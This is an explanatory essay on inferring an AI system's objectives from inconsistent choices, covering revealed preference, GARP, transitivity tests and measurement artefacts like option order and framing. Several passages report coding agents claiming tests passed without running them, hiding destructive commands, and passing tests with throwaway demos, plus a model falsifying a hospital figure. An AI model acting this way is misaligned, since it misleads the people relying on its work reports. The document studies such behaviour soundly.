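# Inferring an AI system's objectives when its choices look inconsistent

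## What it means to infer an objective from behaviour

Inferring an objective from behaviour means watching what an agent does and working out what it acts as if it were trying to achieve. Economists do this with shoppers and car buyers. They call the preferences they infer from choices *revealed preferences*, as opposed to the ones people state. Computer scientists use *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) to infer a reward function from observed behaviour, often so that a machine can then train on it. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) cites a Google Maps project that estimated travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips and used them to recommend better routes.

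Both traditions usually assume that agents choose sensibly, or nearly so. That assumption is tolerable for commuters but less reliable for AI systems built on language models, which may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, choose an option that is worse in every respect than another available option, or say they will do one thing and then do another.

For example, a coding agent, a language model that edits a software repository and runs commands there without anyone watching each step, might have a bug to fix. It can run the full tests before delivering, ship a quick patch, or stop and ask the user. When choosing between two options at a time, it picks the tests over the patch, the patch over asking, and asking over the tests. It also writes in its plan that the tests should come first, and then skips them.

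This agent is invented, but real agents have behaved in some of the same ways. Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, ran fourteen coding-agent set-ups through six scenarios, three times each, and compared what each agent reported with its own command log. In five of its eighteen runs, Google's Gemini CLI claimed that tests passed without running any, ran a destructive command without mentioning it, or edited files and then said almost nothing. Anthropic's Claude Code did one of these things in two runs, and most set-ups never did any of them. *SCATE* (2026) describes a Gemini CLI session that ended with the agent reporting tests as "generated and verified" when they exercised 31% of the branches in the code.

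### States, rewards and planners

The *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next. For the coding agent, this includes the code, the instruction, the length of the test suite and whether the user is online. An *action* is what the agent does in a given state, and the *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. With enough runs, an observer can estimate the policy, but they have to infer everything else, including the agent's objective.

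A *reward function* R gives a number to each state and action. The modeller treats the agent as pursuing the largest expected total over time,

R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A *utility function* U is simpler. It gives a number to each outcome, so that U(i) > U(j) exactly when the agent prefers i to j. The coding agent's choices, taken at face value, admit no such function. They would require U(tests) > U(patch) > U(ask) > U(tests), and no number exceeds itself. (For choices made from budgets, economists check the same thing with a condition called GARP, the generalised axiom of revealed preference.)

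The last term is the *planner*, the process, perfect or faulty, that turns an objective into a policy. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, write this as p(R) = π, where planner p turns reward function R into policy π. They wanted a separate term because people err systematically as well as at random, and a method that allows only for random error will mistake a habit for a preference. The coding agent that skips the tests, for example, may have a reward function that favours correct code and a planner that looks only one step ahead, so that it never considers next week's bug reports. Or it may have a reward function that favours speed and a faultless planner. Both pairs produce the same behaviour. Any claim about the agent's objective therefore implies a claim about how well the agent pursues it, even if nobody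 states the second claim.

### Training reward, objective and stated goal

People use "goal" to mean at least three things. The *training reward* is the score used to train the system, such as the share of hidden tests that a coding agent's code passes. The *objective* is what the system acts as if it were pursuing. The *stated goal* is what the system writes when someone asks what its goal is.

An AI system can learn an objective that differs from its training reward even when training goes well. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the only reward came from touching a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still dodged the obstacles competently and ran to the end, but it mostly ignored the coin. It had learned something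 like "go right". Nobody could have seen this in the training levels, because both objectives produce the same behaviour there. The agent's behaviour in the altered levels was also consistent with heading for the wall at the end, and it took further experiments to favour "go right". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) classifies such cases as goal misgeneralisation. It also describes goal misspecification, where the developer or user supplies an imperfect proxy for the intended goal, and gives the example of an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators but no better at being correct.

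*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses the term *behavioral objective* for the objective a system acts as if it is pursuing, and defines it as whatever perfect inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) would recover. The paper distinguishes this from the criterion a system may use internally, if it works by searching through options and scoring them. The distinction is a good one, but the definition leaves open whether perfect IRL allows for mistakes and which reward function it returns when several fit equally well. These questions matter little for a consistent agent, but they are most of the problem when the agent is inconsistent.

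Stated goals raise a different problem. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) borrows from economics the distinction between the principles a language model states in answer to abstract questions and the pattern of its decisions in concrete cases. Between these two is the ranking that emerges when a model chooses among hypothetical outcomes. Such a ranking can predict a model's choices without motivating its work, as Zhou and Ackerman (2026) found in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as lives saved in one country or another, and fitted a ranking for each model and topic. The rankings predicted about 94% of choices they had not been fitted to. The models then did writing tasks framed as a competition, with the promise that if the piece won, a sponsor would fund an outcome from either the top or the bottom third of the model's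 own ranking. Blind judges preferred the work done for the top-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is about chance. Work done after a plain exhortation to do well won 76.8% of its comparisons, so the models had room to improve and the judges could tell. Quality also fell when the sponsor's cause was harmful, so the models did not ignore the offer entirely.

The coding agent's statement that "tests should come first" is evidence about its stated goal. Determining whether it is also evidence about the agent's objective requires examining the agent's behaviour.

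### Dominated and akratic choices

An agent makes a *dominated choice* when it picks an option, or a sequence of options, even though another available one is better by every standard attributed to the agent. Suppose the coding agent has three standards: how likely the code is to work, how soon the job is done, and how closely the result matches what the user wanted. Running the tests does best on the first, the quick patch on the second and asking the user on the third, so none of the three dominates another. The agent would make a dominated choice if it added an unrequested rewrite of a neighbouring module to the quick patch and shipped both untested, because that is slower than the patch alone, more likely to break and further from the request.

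An *akratic choice* is an intentional choice that goes against what the agent judges best at that moment. (Akrasia is the philosophers' word for weakness of will.) We can identify a dominated choice by comparing the options alone, but to identify an akratic one we have to compare the act with the agent's judgement. A choice can therefore be either one without being the other. If the agent rewrites the neighbouring module because it wrongly believes the bug is there, its choice is dominated but not akratic. If it judges the tests best and ships the patch anyway, the choice is akratic but not dominated, since the patch really is quicker.

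A mismatch between what an agent says and what it does is not enough for akrasia. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) calls it a "plan declaration–execution gap" when an agent declares one plan and carries out another, but an agent that changed its mind halfway would show that gap too. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes a scenario closer to akrasia. A hospital administrator called Dana must report an average waiting time of 38 minutes, and a bonus that covers her job depends on the average being below 30. Asked about Dana in the third person, the open model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct consistently judged the honest entry right. Told that it was Dana, it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 tries. The model contradicted itself, but its judgement and its act came from separate queries, so the result leaves open what it "judged" when it acted.

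An agent's knowledge further complicates the inference. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) put a model in a small text maze and describe three cases in which it correctly reported that a direction was blocked and then moved in that direction anyway. Moving into a wall gets the agent nowhere, so the move is dominated when a useful one is available. But it may not be akratic, or against the agent's own judgment, because knowing that there is a wall is not quite the same as judging the move a bad one. And an agent that does badly because it lacks information shouldn't be held to the standard of one that had it. *STOCKTAKE* (2026) applies this point to measurement, arguing that the loss from failing to act on what one knows must be measured against a reference policy that lacks exactly the information the agent lacks.

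Sequences of choices need separate treatment, because every step may look fine on its own. Suppose the coding agent starts with a plan to run the tests. It prefers asking to running the tests, so it switches. It prefers the patch to asking, so it switches again. It prefers the tests to the patch, so it returns to its first plan. If each switch takes a minute, leaves a stray edit in the code and loses a detail of the request, the agent ends up worse off by all three standards than if it had never switched. Philosophers and economists call this a money pump. No single switch went against the agent's preferences, so an observer who checked the switches one at a time would find nothing to object to. The rewrite of the neighbouring module is bad as a single choice, whereas the fault here is that the three preferences form a cycle.

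Whether one option dominates another depends on which standards we list, and the list may be wrong. *Building to the Test* (2026) reports that coding agents with access to the tests satisfied them with a throwaway demo and left the requested library unused or missing. This looks foolish to someone who wants a library, but it makes sense if the standard is passing the tests.

### Five explanations, and what each predicts

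Why care which objective lies behind a pattern of choices, if one already has the pattern? Because the pattern covers only the situations in which somebody observed it. *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that very different motives can produce identical behaviour in training, such as exploiting every flaw in the grading, and then lead to radically different behaviour once the system is in use. So suppose that the coding agent's owners move it to a payments service, where a bad patch costs far more than before. At least five explanations fit its record so far, and they disagree about what it will do there. (More than one may hold at once.)

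It may have *one objective, pursued with mistakes*. Say it ranks tests above patch above asking, and goes wrong when it picks asking over tests. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, list several ways to go wrong: giving later consequences too little weight, looking only one step ahead, choosing imprecisely among the options, repeating the previous action, and lapsing into choices unrelated to value. The usual model of imprecise choice is the *Boltzmann-rational* agent, which chooses better options more often, with probabilities that grow exponentially in their value. If the tests beat the patch by one unit of value, such an agent runs them 73% of the time, and if the gap grows to four units, 98%. Prediction: on the payments service the costly slips become rare. (This won't hold for a short-sighted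 agent if the cost of a bad patch only arrives next month.)

The agent may have *one objective over options that the observer describes too coarsely*. "Run the full tests" might take two minutes in one repository and two hours in another, and "ask the user" is a different option at three in the morning than during the day. If the agent chose tests over the patch where the suite was short, and asking over tests where it was long, its preferences were not cyclic. Rawat and Rust note that in the standard model an optimal policy almost always picks one definite action in each state. Economists account for seemingly random choices by assuming that the decision-maker sees more of the state than the economist does. If this explanation is right, the agent's choices on the payments service will look erratic until someone records the length of the suite and whether the user is awake, and will then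 look consistent.

The agent may instead have *one objective whose weighting shifts over time*. Correctness might count heavily at the start of a session and speed near the deadline. Okcu and colleagues saw preferences change on a much shorter timescale. They interrupted a model's reasoning at many points in the maze and forced a choice, and its favoured move changed six times on average before it settled. Changes in the model's reported beliefs did not consistently explain the switches, though that alone doesn't show that the weighting changed. If this explanation is right, the agent should test its early payments fixes, ship the late ones untested, and start testing again in a new session.

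The agent may have *several objectives*. For example, it might have three rankings, each consistent on its own: tests, patch, ask; patch, ask, tests; and ask, tests, patch. If it draws one at random for each choice, with equal chances, then tests beat the patch two times in three, the patch beats asking two times in three, and asking beats the tests two times in three, which is the coding agent's cycle. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) propose this kind of mixture for real models in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. When they asked GPT-OSS 20B whom a runaway car should sacrifice, it picked the male athlete over the male executive, the executive over the old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. They say only that the model behaves "as if" it had several orderings, and make no claim about its internal mechanism. They also note that independent random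 noise around one ranking cannot produce such a cycle in the underlying choice probabilities. A single observed cycle may therefore be a fluke, but one that persists over hundreds of repetitions requires either a systematic mistake or one of the other explanations. If the agent does have several objectives of this kind, it should still split about equally among all three options when offered them on the payments service, because higher stakes do not change its chance of drawing each ranking.

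Last, the agent may have *no stable objective*. Strictly, any behaviour maximises some reward function. Hubinger and colleagues observe that even a bottle cap maximises the reward function that gives 1 for doing what the cap does and 0 for anything else. Such an objective only restates the observed behaviour, so it can't predict what the system will do in a new case. Abels and colleagues cite research in which language models' choices vary with the order of the options, the assigned persona and the presentation of the task. Parikh found that Gemini 3.5 Flash, a Google model, silently went along with a user's false claim in three of six replies when it ran in one piece of agent software, and in six of six when it ran in another. These samples are tiny, and such a shift is also compatible with a stable objective that has been described too coarsely. If the agent on the payments service has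 no stable objective, reordering the menu or changing the software around the model should affect its choices more than the money at stake does.

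## Testing whether choices fit one ranking

The coding agent's cycle could be due to chance. Three pairwise choices can come out in eight ways, two of which are cycles, so an agent that tossed a coin each time would produce a cycle a quarter of the time and look perfectly consistent the rest of the time. One round of questions is therefore very weak evidence for or against a single ranking.

A proper test starts with options close enough in value that the agent could plausibly choose either, since almost any agent looks consistent when one option is far better than the other. The observer offers the same choices many times, looks for patterns that no single ranking allows, and measures how large the violations are. The observer then checks whether an agent with no ranking at all would have failed the test, because a pass means little without that check.

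### Choices from budgets

Economists have the cleanest version of this test, but it only works when the options have prices. Suppose the coding agent has 10 credits a day to spend on test runs and code reviews by a second model. On Monday a test run costs 2 credits and a review costs 1, and the agent buys 4 runs and 2 reviews. On Tuesday the prices swap, and it buys 2 runs and 4 reviews. Listing test runs first, economists would write these choices as (4, 2) at prices (2, 1) and (2, 4) at prices (1, 2).

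The agent spent ten credits each day. On Monday it bought (4, 2), although (2, 4) would have cost only 2×2 + 1×4 = 8 credits. If the agent always wants more of both goods, this choice reveals that it prefers (4, 2) to (2, 4), because it could have bought (2, 4) and had two credits left over. On Tuesday it bought (2, 4), although (4, 2) would have cost only 8 credits. By the same reasoning, this choice reveals the opposite preference.

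GARP rules out this pattern and longer versions of it. Write x_t for the bundle the agent chose at prices p_t, and p_t·x_s for what bundle x_s would have cost at those prices. As Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, sets it out, choice t directly reveals a preference for x_t over x_s if the agent could have afforded x_s at the time, that is, if p_t·x_s ≤ p_t·x_t. Chains count too: a preference for x over y and another for y over z together reveal one for x over z. GARP then requires that

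if the choices reveal a preference for x_t over x_s, then p_s·x_t ≥ p_s·x_s.

The test requires that the preferred bundle was not the cheaper one on the day the agent chose the other. The coding agent fails because the preferred bundle cost 8 that day and the one it chose cost 10.

Afriat's theorem, which the economist Sydney Afriat published in 1967, states that a finite set of choices from budgets satisfies GARP if and only if the agent could have been maximising a single utility function throughout, one in which more is always better.

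A utility maximiser must satisfy GARP. If the agent chose x_t when it could afford x_s, then x_t has at least as much utility as x_s, and the same holds along any chain of such choices. Now suppose x_t was cheaper than x_s when the agent chose x_s. The agent could have bought x_t and spent the change on a little more of something. That bundle would be better than x_t and therefore better than x_s, so a maximiser would not have chosen x_s.

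The other direction is surprising because it derives a utility function solely from the absence of contradictions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) proves it for data without exact ties. If the choices satisfy GARP, then on at least one day the agent could afford none of the other bundles it ever chose. Otherwise, one could start at any day, move to a day whose chosen bundle was affordable on the first, and keep going in the same way. With finitely many days, this path must eventually return to a day it has already visited, and that loop violates GARP. To build the ranking, one places the bundle from the day with no affordable alternatives at the bottom, sets that day aside, and repeats the process with the remaining days.

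This ranks every bundle the agent chose. To extend the ranking to bundles it never chose, give each day k a utility level φ_k and a positive number λ_k, roughly the value of one more credit that day, and define

U(x) = the smallest of φ_k + λ_k p_k·(x − x_k) over all days k.

The numbers have to satisfy *Afriat's inequalities*, φ_s ≤ φ_k + λ_k p_k·(x_s − x_k) for every pair of days, so that U(x_k) comes out as exactly φ_k. The ranking guarantees a solution. Work down from the top, and give each new day a φ low enough to satisfy the inequalities for the days above it. The bundles above were all unaffordable on the new day, so a large enough λ takes care of the rest. Now consider any bundle x that the agent could have afforded on day k. Its cost was at most that of x_k, so the term for day k is at most φ_k, and U(x) can't exceed U(x_k). The agent therefore chose the best affordable bundle every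 day. (Ties need a longer argument, but the theorem still holds.)

### Measuring the violation

GARP is a pass-or-fail test. *GARP-EFM* (Aguiar and Kashaev, 2026) applied it to an experiment in which 154 people each made 50 choices among three goods, and only 20 passed. An observer usually wants to know how far an agent is from passing, and economists have several indices that measure this.

The *critical cost efficiency index* (CCEI) measures how far the budgets must shrink to remove the contradictions. For a number e between 0 and 1, a choice counts as revealing a preference over another bundle only if that bundle cost at most e times what the agent spent. The CCEI is the largest e at which no violation remains. On each day, the coding agent spent 10 and turned down a bundle costing 8. Below e = 0.8, neither comparison counts. At 0.8, both count, but only as exact ties, which GARP allows.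 Above 0.8, the contradiction returns, so the CCEI is 0.8. People often read this as the agent wasting up to a fifth of its budget, though Andrews cites objections to such readings.

An exact tie in cost can also give inconsistent choices a perfect CCEI. Suppose the agent had bought (3, 4) on Tuesday instead. At Monday's prices, that bundle costs exactly 10, the same as Monday's bundle. At Tuesday's prices, it costs 11 and Monday's bundle costs 8, so the choices violate GARP. But any e below 1 removes Monday's comparison, so the CCEI is 1. Andrews proves that this problem has probability zero if the observer draws prices at random from a continuous range, each choice uses up its budget, and each choice depends only on that day's prices and income.

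The *money pump index* measures what a trader could extract from the agent. The trader buys (2, 4) on Monday for 8 credits and sells it to the agent on Tuesday for 10. They also buy (4, 2) on Tuesday for 8 and sell it for 10 when Monday's prices return. For a cycle of choices, the index is the total of these margins divided by what the agent spent:

[(10 − 8) + (10 − 8)] / (10 + 10) = 0.2.

It is positive exactly when GARP fails, so it also detects the violation in the case with (3, 4), where it equals 3/21, or about 0.14. Its drawback is that it can jump when a choice changes slightly, which matters when training a model on it.

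The *Houtman–Maks share* is the largest share of choices one can keep without a violation. Here it is one half, because dropping either day's purchase leaves a single choice, which can't produce a violation on its own.

These indices are sensitive to different errors. If the agent badly misread one price in a hundred purchases, its Houtman–Maks share would be 0.99, but its CCEI might be very low. An agent that made a small error in every purchase could have a low Houtman–Maks share and a high CCEI.

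### Would a random agent have passed?

The economist Stephen Bronars proposed in 1987 that researchers run their test on imaginary buyers who choose at random, and count how many fail. For the Monday and Tuesday budgets, we can calculate the failure rate by hand if we assume the buyer is equally likely to pick any point on each day's budget line, including fractions. The two lines cross where the buyer gets 3⅓ of each good. Monday's purchase is affordable on Tuesday only if it includes at least 3⅓ test runs, and since it can include anything from 0 to 5, the chance is one third. By symmetry, the chance that Tuesday's purchase was affordable on Monday is also one third. The buyer fails only if both happen, so the chance of failing is one in nine.

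So if the coding agent had passed this test, we would have learned almost nothing, since eight out of nine random buyers pass too. Repetition helps a lot, because with n choices at each set of prices, the random buyer fails with probability (1 − (2/3)ⁿ)², which is 75% for five choices and 97% for ten. Raising the budget while keeping the prices fixed doesn't help, because the budget lines then never cross and no agent that spends everything can fail.

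In a well-known early study from 2023, Chen, Liu, Shan and Zhong gave GPT-3.5 budget problems about risk, time, social preferences and food. Its average CCEI was above 0.997 in all four areas, higher than people achieve in comparable experiments. Andrews accepts that the tests had enough power for their purpose, but notes that they used only two goods and relatively few budgets. The 0.997 therefore shouldn't be compared with the average of 0.870 among the people in Aguiar and Kashaev's data, who faced 50 budgets and three goods and so had many more chances to contradict themselves. GPT-3.5 is also several generations old now, so the figure is mainly of historical interest.

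### Repeated choices between pairs

When the options have no prices, as with running the tests, shipping a patch and asking the user, the observer repeatedly offers the agent two at a time and records p_ij, the share of times the agent picks i over j. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) points out that some variation is not a sign of irrationality, but the observer then needs a standard for how lopsided the choices must be to count as a preference.

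The simplest measure is *cycle probability*, the chance that three options drawn at random form a cycle. It is 0 when choices fit a ranking perfectly and 25% when they are made by coin toss. The test is more demanding with more options. Five options make ten pairs, so the majority choices can form 1,024 patterns, of which only 120 are rankings. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) therefore note in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* that only 12% of all possible sets of choice probabilities over five options would pass.

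That 12% refers to *weak stochastic transitivity*, which requires that if the agent picks i over j at least half the time, and j over k at least half the time, it also picks i over k at least half the time. In other words, the majority choices contain no cycle. This is a reasonable minimum, but it is too lenient for testing the hypothesis that the agent has one ranking and departs from it only through random noise, because that hypothesis implies much more.

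To see why, suppose each option has a fixed value u, and the agent adds a fresh random error to each value before comparing them, with errors drawn from the same distribution for every option. Then p_ij depends only on the gap u_i − u_j and never falls as the gap grows. If i is at least as good as j, and j at least as good as k, the gap from i to k is at least as large as either of the smaller gaps. So the agent must pick i over k at least as reliably as it makes the easier-to-confuse choices:

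if p_ij ≥ ½ and p_jk ≥ ½, then p_ik ≥ the larger of p_ij and p_jk.

This is *strong stochastic transitivity*. Say the coding agent picks tests over the patch 70% of the time, the patch over asking 70% of the time, and tests over asking 55% of the time. There is no cycle, and weak stochastic transitivity holds. But the strong version requires at least 70% for the last pair, and a Boltzmann-rational agent, for whom the odds multiply, would pick tests over asking 84% of the time. An observer who counted only cycles would miss the problem. (There is also a moderate version, with the smaller of the two probabilities in place of the larger. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) gives formal definitions of all three, and the agent fails the moderate one as well.)

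Chawla and colleagues applied the strong test to seven open-weight models. They gave each model 50 items of one kind, such as jokes or US cities, and asked about every pair in four wordings and both orders. They then compared the average shortfall from strong stochastic transitivity with shortfalls simulated from a single noisy ranking. The models failed in nearly every case, and they still failed when the wording and order were fixed.

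That is good evidence against one ranking with equal noise on every option, but weaker evidence against a single ranking in general. The derivation above requires the errors to be equally large. Suppose the tests are worth 2 on average to the coding agent, with a standard deviation of 3 because so much depends on the repository, while the patch is worth 1 and asking is worth 0, both with a standard deviation of 0.1. With normally distributed errors, the agent picks the patch over asking almost every time, but tests over asking only 75% of the time. This violates the strong condition, although the agent has one ranking and its majority choices never cycle. Something similar may explain the choices between cities, where the question was which had the larger population, because a model that knows some cities well and others vaguely would have unequal errors around a single ranking. Testing whether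 several rankings explain the data better requires a different kind of model.

### How consistent are language models?

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), the study that did most to start this line of work, found a lot of consistency in models' choices. The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of states of the world, from "You receive a pet parrot" to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They asked each of 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models which of two outcomes it preferred, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer, and pooled the answers from both orderings of each pair. Since 500 outcomes make almost 125,000 pairs, they sampled the most informative ones and fitted a *Thurstonian* model, in which each outcome's utility follows a bell curve with its own mean and variance. They also measured the probability of cycles, in which a model prefers X to Y,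 Y to Z, and Z to X. This probability fell steeply as models became more capable and dropped below 1% for the largest. Random choices would give 25%.

The larger models were also more decisive, and the two findings partly overlap, because a model that answers close to fifty-fifty will produce cycles by chance. The outcomes varied enormously, which makes consistency easier than it would be among similar options, such as 50 jokes. The study also measured only stated preferences, since the models named the outcomes they preferred but their choices had no consequences. Andrews calls the strength of the finding contested and cites later stress tests by Ajayi and colleagues (2026) that found substantial incoherence.

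Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, dealt with the last of these problems by making models do what they chose. They tested 20 models from ten providers, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one experiment a model saw two questions in the style of the website Quora, wrote "A" or "B" on the first line, and then had to answer the question it had picked. There were 200 questions, and each model faced 900 pairs. In another experiment the options were professional tasks from GDPval, a benchmark of work from 44 occupations, and the model had to start on the task it chose. (The researchers cut these answers off after 300 tokens, but the models had no way of knowing that.)

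Given a choice between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, models generally chose the shorter one more often when the task was tedious, like sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, like writing metaphors. They strongly avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. For nearly all models, the highest-ranked questions were those the researchers had written to elicit the sort of essay models produce when told to write about anything.

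On the Quora questions, more capable models had fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the logarithm of cycle probability. But some models strongly preferred whichever option came first, or whichever came second. In the most extreme case, Llama 3.3 70B favoured the first of two GDPval tasks by odds of 257 to 1. Wang and colleagues shuffled the positions, so a model that chose purely by position would appear to choose at random and produce cycles a quarter of the time. When they left out the models with a strong position bias, the correlation on Quora weakened to −0.60 among the remaining 14. The rank correlation, which is less sensitive to outlying models, weakened from −0.65 to −0.43 and was no longer statistically significant. On GDPval, the correlation among the remaining 13 models was only −0.25, which is compatible with no relationship.

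Wang and colleagues consider the unfiltered results more representative because cycles are incoherent whatever their cause. That is fair for predicting how a model will behave, but less helpful for inferring what it is pursuing, because a habit of picking the first option isn't evidence of which task the model would rather do. I would say that capable models do cycle less, and that an unknown part of the improvement comes from being less sensitive to the order of the options.

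Earlier work with more repetition reached a similar result, at least for simple choices. Song and colleagues had ten versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 choose between gambles 60,000 times, in six formats. They ran 600 statistical comparisons, half testing weak stochastic transitivity and half testing a model in which the agent draws a ranking at random for each choice. Only 11 gave substantial evidence of a violation, and 10 of those were violations of the random-ranking model. All 11 came from versions tuned for chat or instructions. These are old models, and they had to answer in a single token without reasoning first.

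### Using GARP to evaluate and train models

Testing choices against GARP requires no answer key, so an observer can generate thousands of budget problems, give them to a model, and compute the CCEI from its answers. Andrews proposes doing this and also using 1 − CCEI as a penalty in training, so that a model learns to choose consistently without anyone specifying what its preferences should be. He recommends keeping the model in one role for each batch of questions, since a model playing a retired investor needn't have the same preferences as one playing a biotechnology expert. The paper does not test the method on a model.

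Aguiar and Kashaev object that such a penalty needs careful tuning and that the CCEI is sensitive to the design of the test. They build GARP into the training data instead. They generated 50,000 imaginary shoppers by drawing random ways to spend a budget and rejecting draws that would violate GARP given the shopper's earlier purchases. They then trained Chronos-2, Amazon's general-purpose forecasting model, on the shoppers' histories and had it predict the later choices of the 154 real people from their first 35. Its error was 31% lower than before this training when predicting one choice ahead, and 17–18% lower over five to fifteen choices. These results don't show how much of the gain came from GARP and how much from practice at dividing a budget. They also measure only how well the model predicts people, not whether its own choices are consistent.

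### What a pass shows

If a one-line script replaced the coding agent and spent half the credits on test runs and half on reviews, it would buy 2.5 runs and 5 reviews at Monday's prices, and 5 runs and 2.5 reviews at Tuesday's. Its choices would satisfy GARP at any prices, because an agent maximising the number of runs multiplied by the number of reviews would also split its budget evenly. But the script doesn't multiply anything or compare bundles, so passing the test shows that a utility function fits the choices, not that the system contains one.

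Passing the test also doesn't identify a single utility function. Krishnamurthy notes that any increasing transformation of a fitted utility fits equally well, and that a finite set of choices can be consistent with more than one ranking of the bundles the agent never chose. The observer therefore gets a set of candidate functions and a range of predictions. For example, given only Monday's purchase of (4, 2), the coding agent should buy fewer than 3⅓ reviews on Tuesday if it is consistent, but any number below that satisfies GARP. The prediction is loose, but the agent's actual purchase of four reviews still refutes it.

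This all assumes that the agent isn't choosing with the observer in mind. Krishnamurthy's main application is to military radar, where one side wants to infer what the other side's radar is optimising. He also considers how a radar can counter this. It can give up a little performance and choose responses that only just satisfy Afriat's inequalities, which makes its utility function much harder for an adversary to identify.

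## Ruling out inconsistency caused by the measurement

Suppose the coding agent has no preference among its three options and takes whichever one the question lists first. An observer who always lists the tests before the patch, the patch before asking, and asking before the tests will record a cycle of preferences. Repeating the questions won't help, because the agent will answer the same way every time, so the observer has to ask them again with the options in the reverse order.

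A habit like this is part of the planner, not the reward function. An observer who mistakes it for a preference will make bad predictions when the agent works without a list.

### Position and labels

Asking about every pair in both orders controls for position. Suppose the coding agent picks the tests over the patch 90% of the time when the tests are listed first (odds of 9) and 60% of the time when they are listed second (odds of 1.5). If being listed first multiplies either option's odds by the same factor, the odds without that factor are the geometric mean of the two, √(9 × 1.5) ≈ 3.7. The agent would then pick the tests about 79% of the time without the position effect, and being listed first multiplies an option's odds by √(9 / 1.5) ≈ 2.4.

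Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, used this correction on twelve models that chose between investment portfolios, each described by an expected return and a standard deviation. The models had to answer with a single token, the unit of text that a language model produces at each step. A model gives each possible next token i a score u_i and picks it with a probability proportional to exp(u_i/τ), where the *temperature* τ controls randomness. This is the Boltzmann formula with scores in place of values. For the seven open-weight models, Buchanan and Foster could therefore read the scores for "A" and "B" directly and treat the gap between them as a gap in utility. For the five proprietary models, they relied mostly on repeated choices.

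After the researchers corrected for position, every model favoured a portfolio with a higher return and a lower risk whenever one was on offer. Claude 4.5 Haiku also passed 86% of the transitivity checks, and the other eleven models passed at least 95%. The models did much worse when the researchers changed something that shouldn't matter. When both labels referred to the same portfolio, most models picked one label nearly every time. Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others also changed the odds of a model choosing one of the original two over the other. GPT-4o's score on this test corresponds to those odds changing by a factor of between five and six.

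So the models' rankings were fairly stable, but the strength of their preferences was not. This is a problem for strong stochastic transitivity and any other test that relies on how strongly the choices favor one option. The labels seem to matter less than position, since replacing A and B with randomly chosen tokens made no meaningful difference. These results all come from models that chose, without reasoning first, between options that differed in only two numbers.

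### Wording and presentation

The form of a question can matter more than the order of the options. In the 1970s, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people often choose a likely small win over an unlikely large one, yet set a higher selling price on the unlikely one. A preregistered experiment in 2026 tested for the same reversal in Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5, using 28 pairs of gambles like an 80% chance of $5 versus a 20% chance of $20. In each of 25,920 separate calls, a model either chose between two gambles or named a selling price for one, without seeing its earlier answers.

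Let c be the share of choices that go to the likely win, and v the share of price comparisons in which the likely win gets the higher price. The two kinds of answer then disagree at a rate of

c(1 − v) + (1 − c)v.

The average disagreement rate was 48.4% at the models' lowest reasoning settings and 30.7% at their highest. Two fair coin tosses also disagree half the time, but equally often in each direction. At the lowest settings, the models chose the likely win but priced the unlikely one higher in 38.9% of cases, and did the opposite in only 9.5%. The difference, 29.4 points, is the average of c − v. It would be close to zero if the answers to both questions came from one ranking with the same amount of noise. Even at the highest settings, it was 20.1 points.

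The models rarely chose the worse gamble when the other was better in every respect, so they could compare gambles well enough. Asking for a choice may draw attention to the probability, and asking for a price may draw it to the payoff, which is a common explanation of the human result. Or the models may have learned the pattern from descriptions of the human experiments. In either case, an observer who pools choices and prices will find a contradiction that neither set of answers contains on its own. If the coding agent chooses the tests over the patch but gives the patch a higher score out of ten, the observer should fit the two kinds of answer separately before concluding anything about its objective.

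Presentation also includes defaults, suggestions and highlighting, which behavioural scientists call *nudges*. In *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026) had models play a game designed for people. Each basket holds a hidden mix of prizes, and the player spends points to reveal the contents before picking a basket. *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports results for the fourteen models. People accepted a default basket about 88% of the time, and several models did so 99–100% of the time. When the researchers highlighted information that led to a poor choice, people used it 57% of the time and most models used it 83–100% of the time. Models that reasoned at length behaved more like people but cost an estimated 30 to 100 times as much.

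These numbers show that small cues can change models' choices a lot, but following a cue isn't always a mistake. In the preprint of the study, *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025), the default was the basket with the most prizes in total, so it was often a good choice. GPT-4o Mini earned about 143 points without a default and 180 with one, while people earned 175. Highlighting reduced the points needed to reveal one kind of prize from three to one, which gives a player that wants to save points a reason to look there first. A consistent agent may respond to a nudge like this because it changes what the options are worth.

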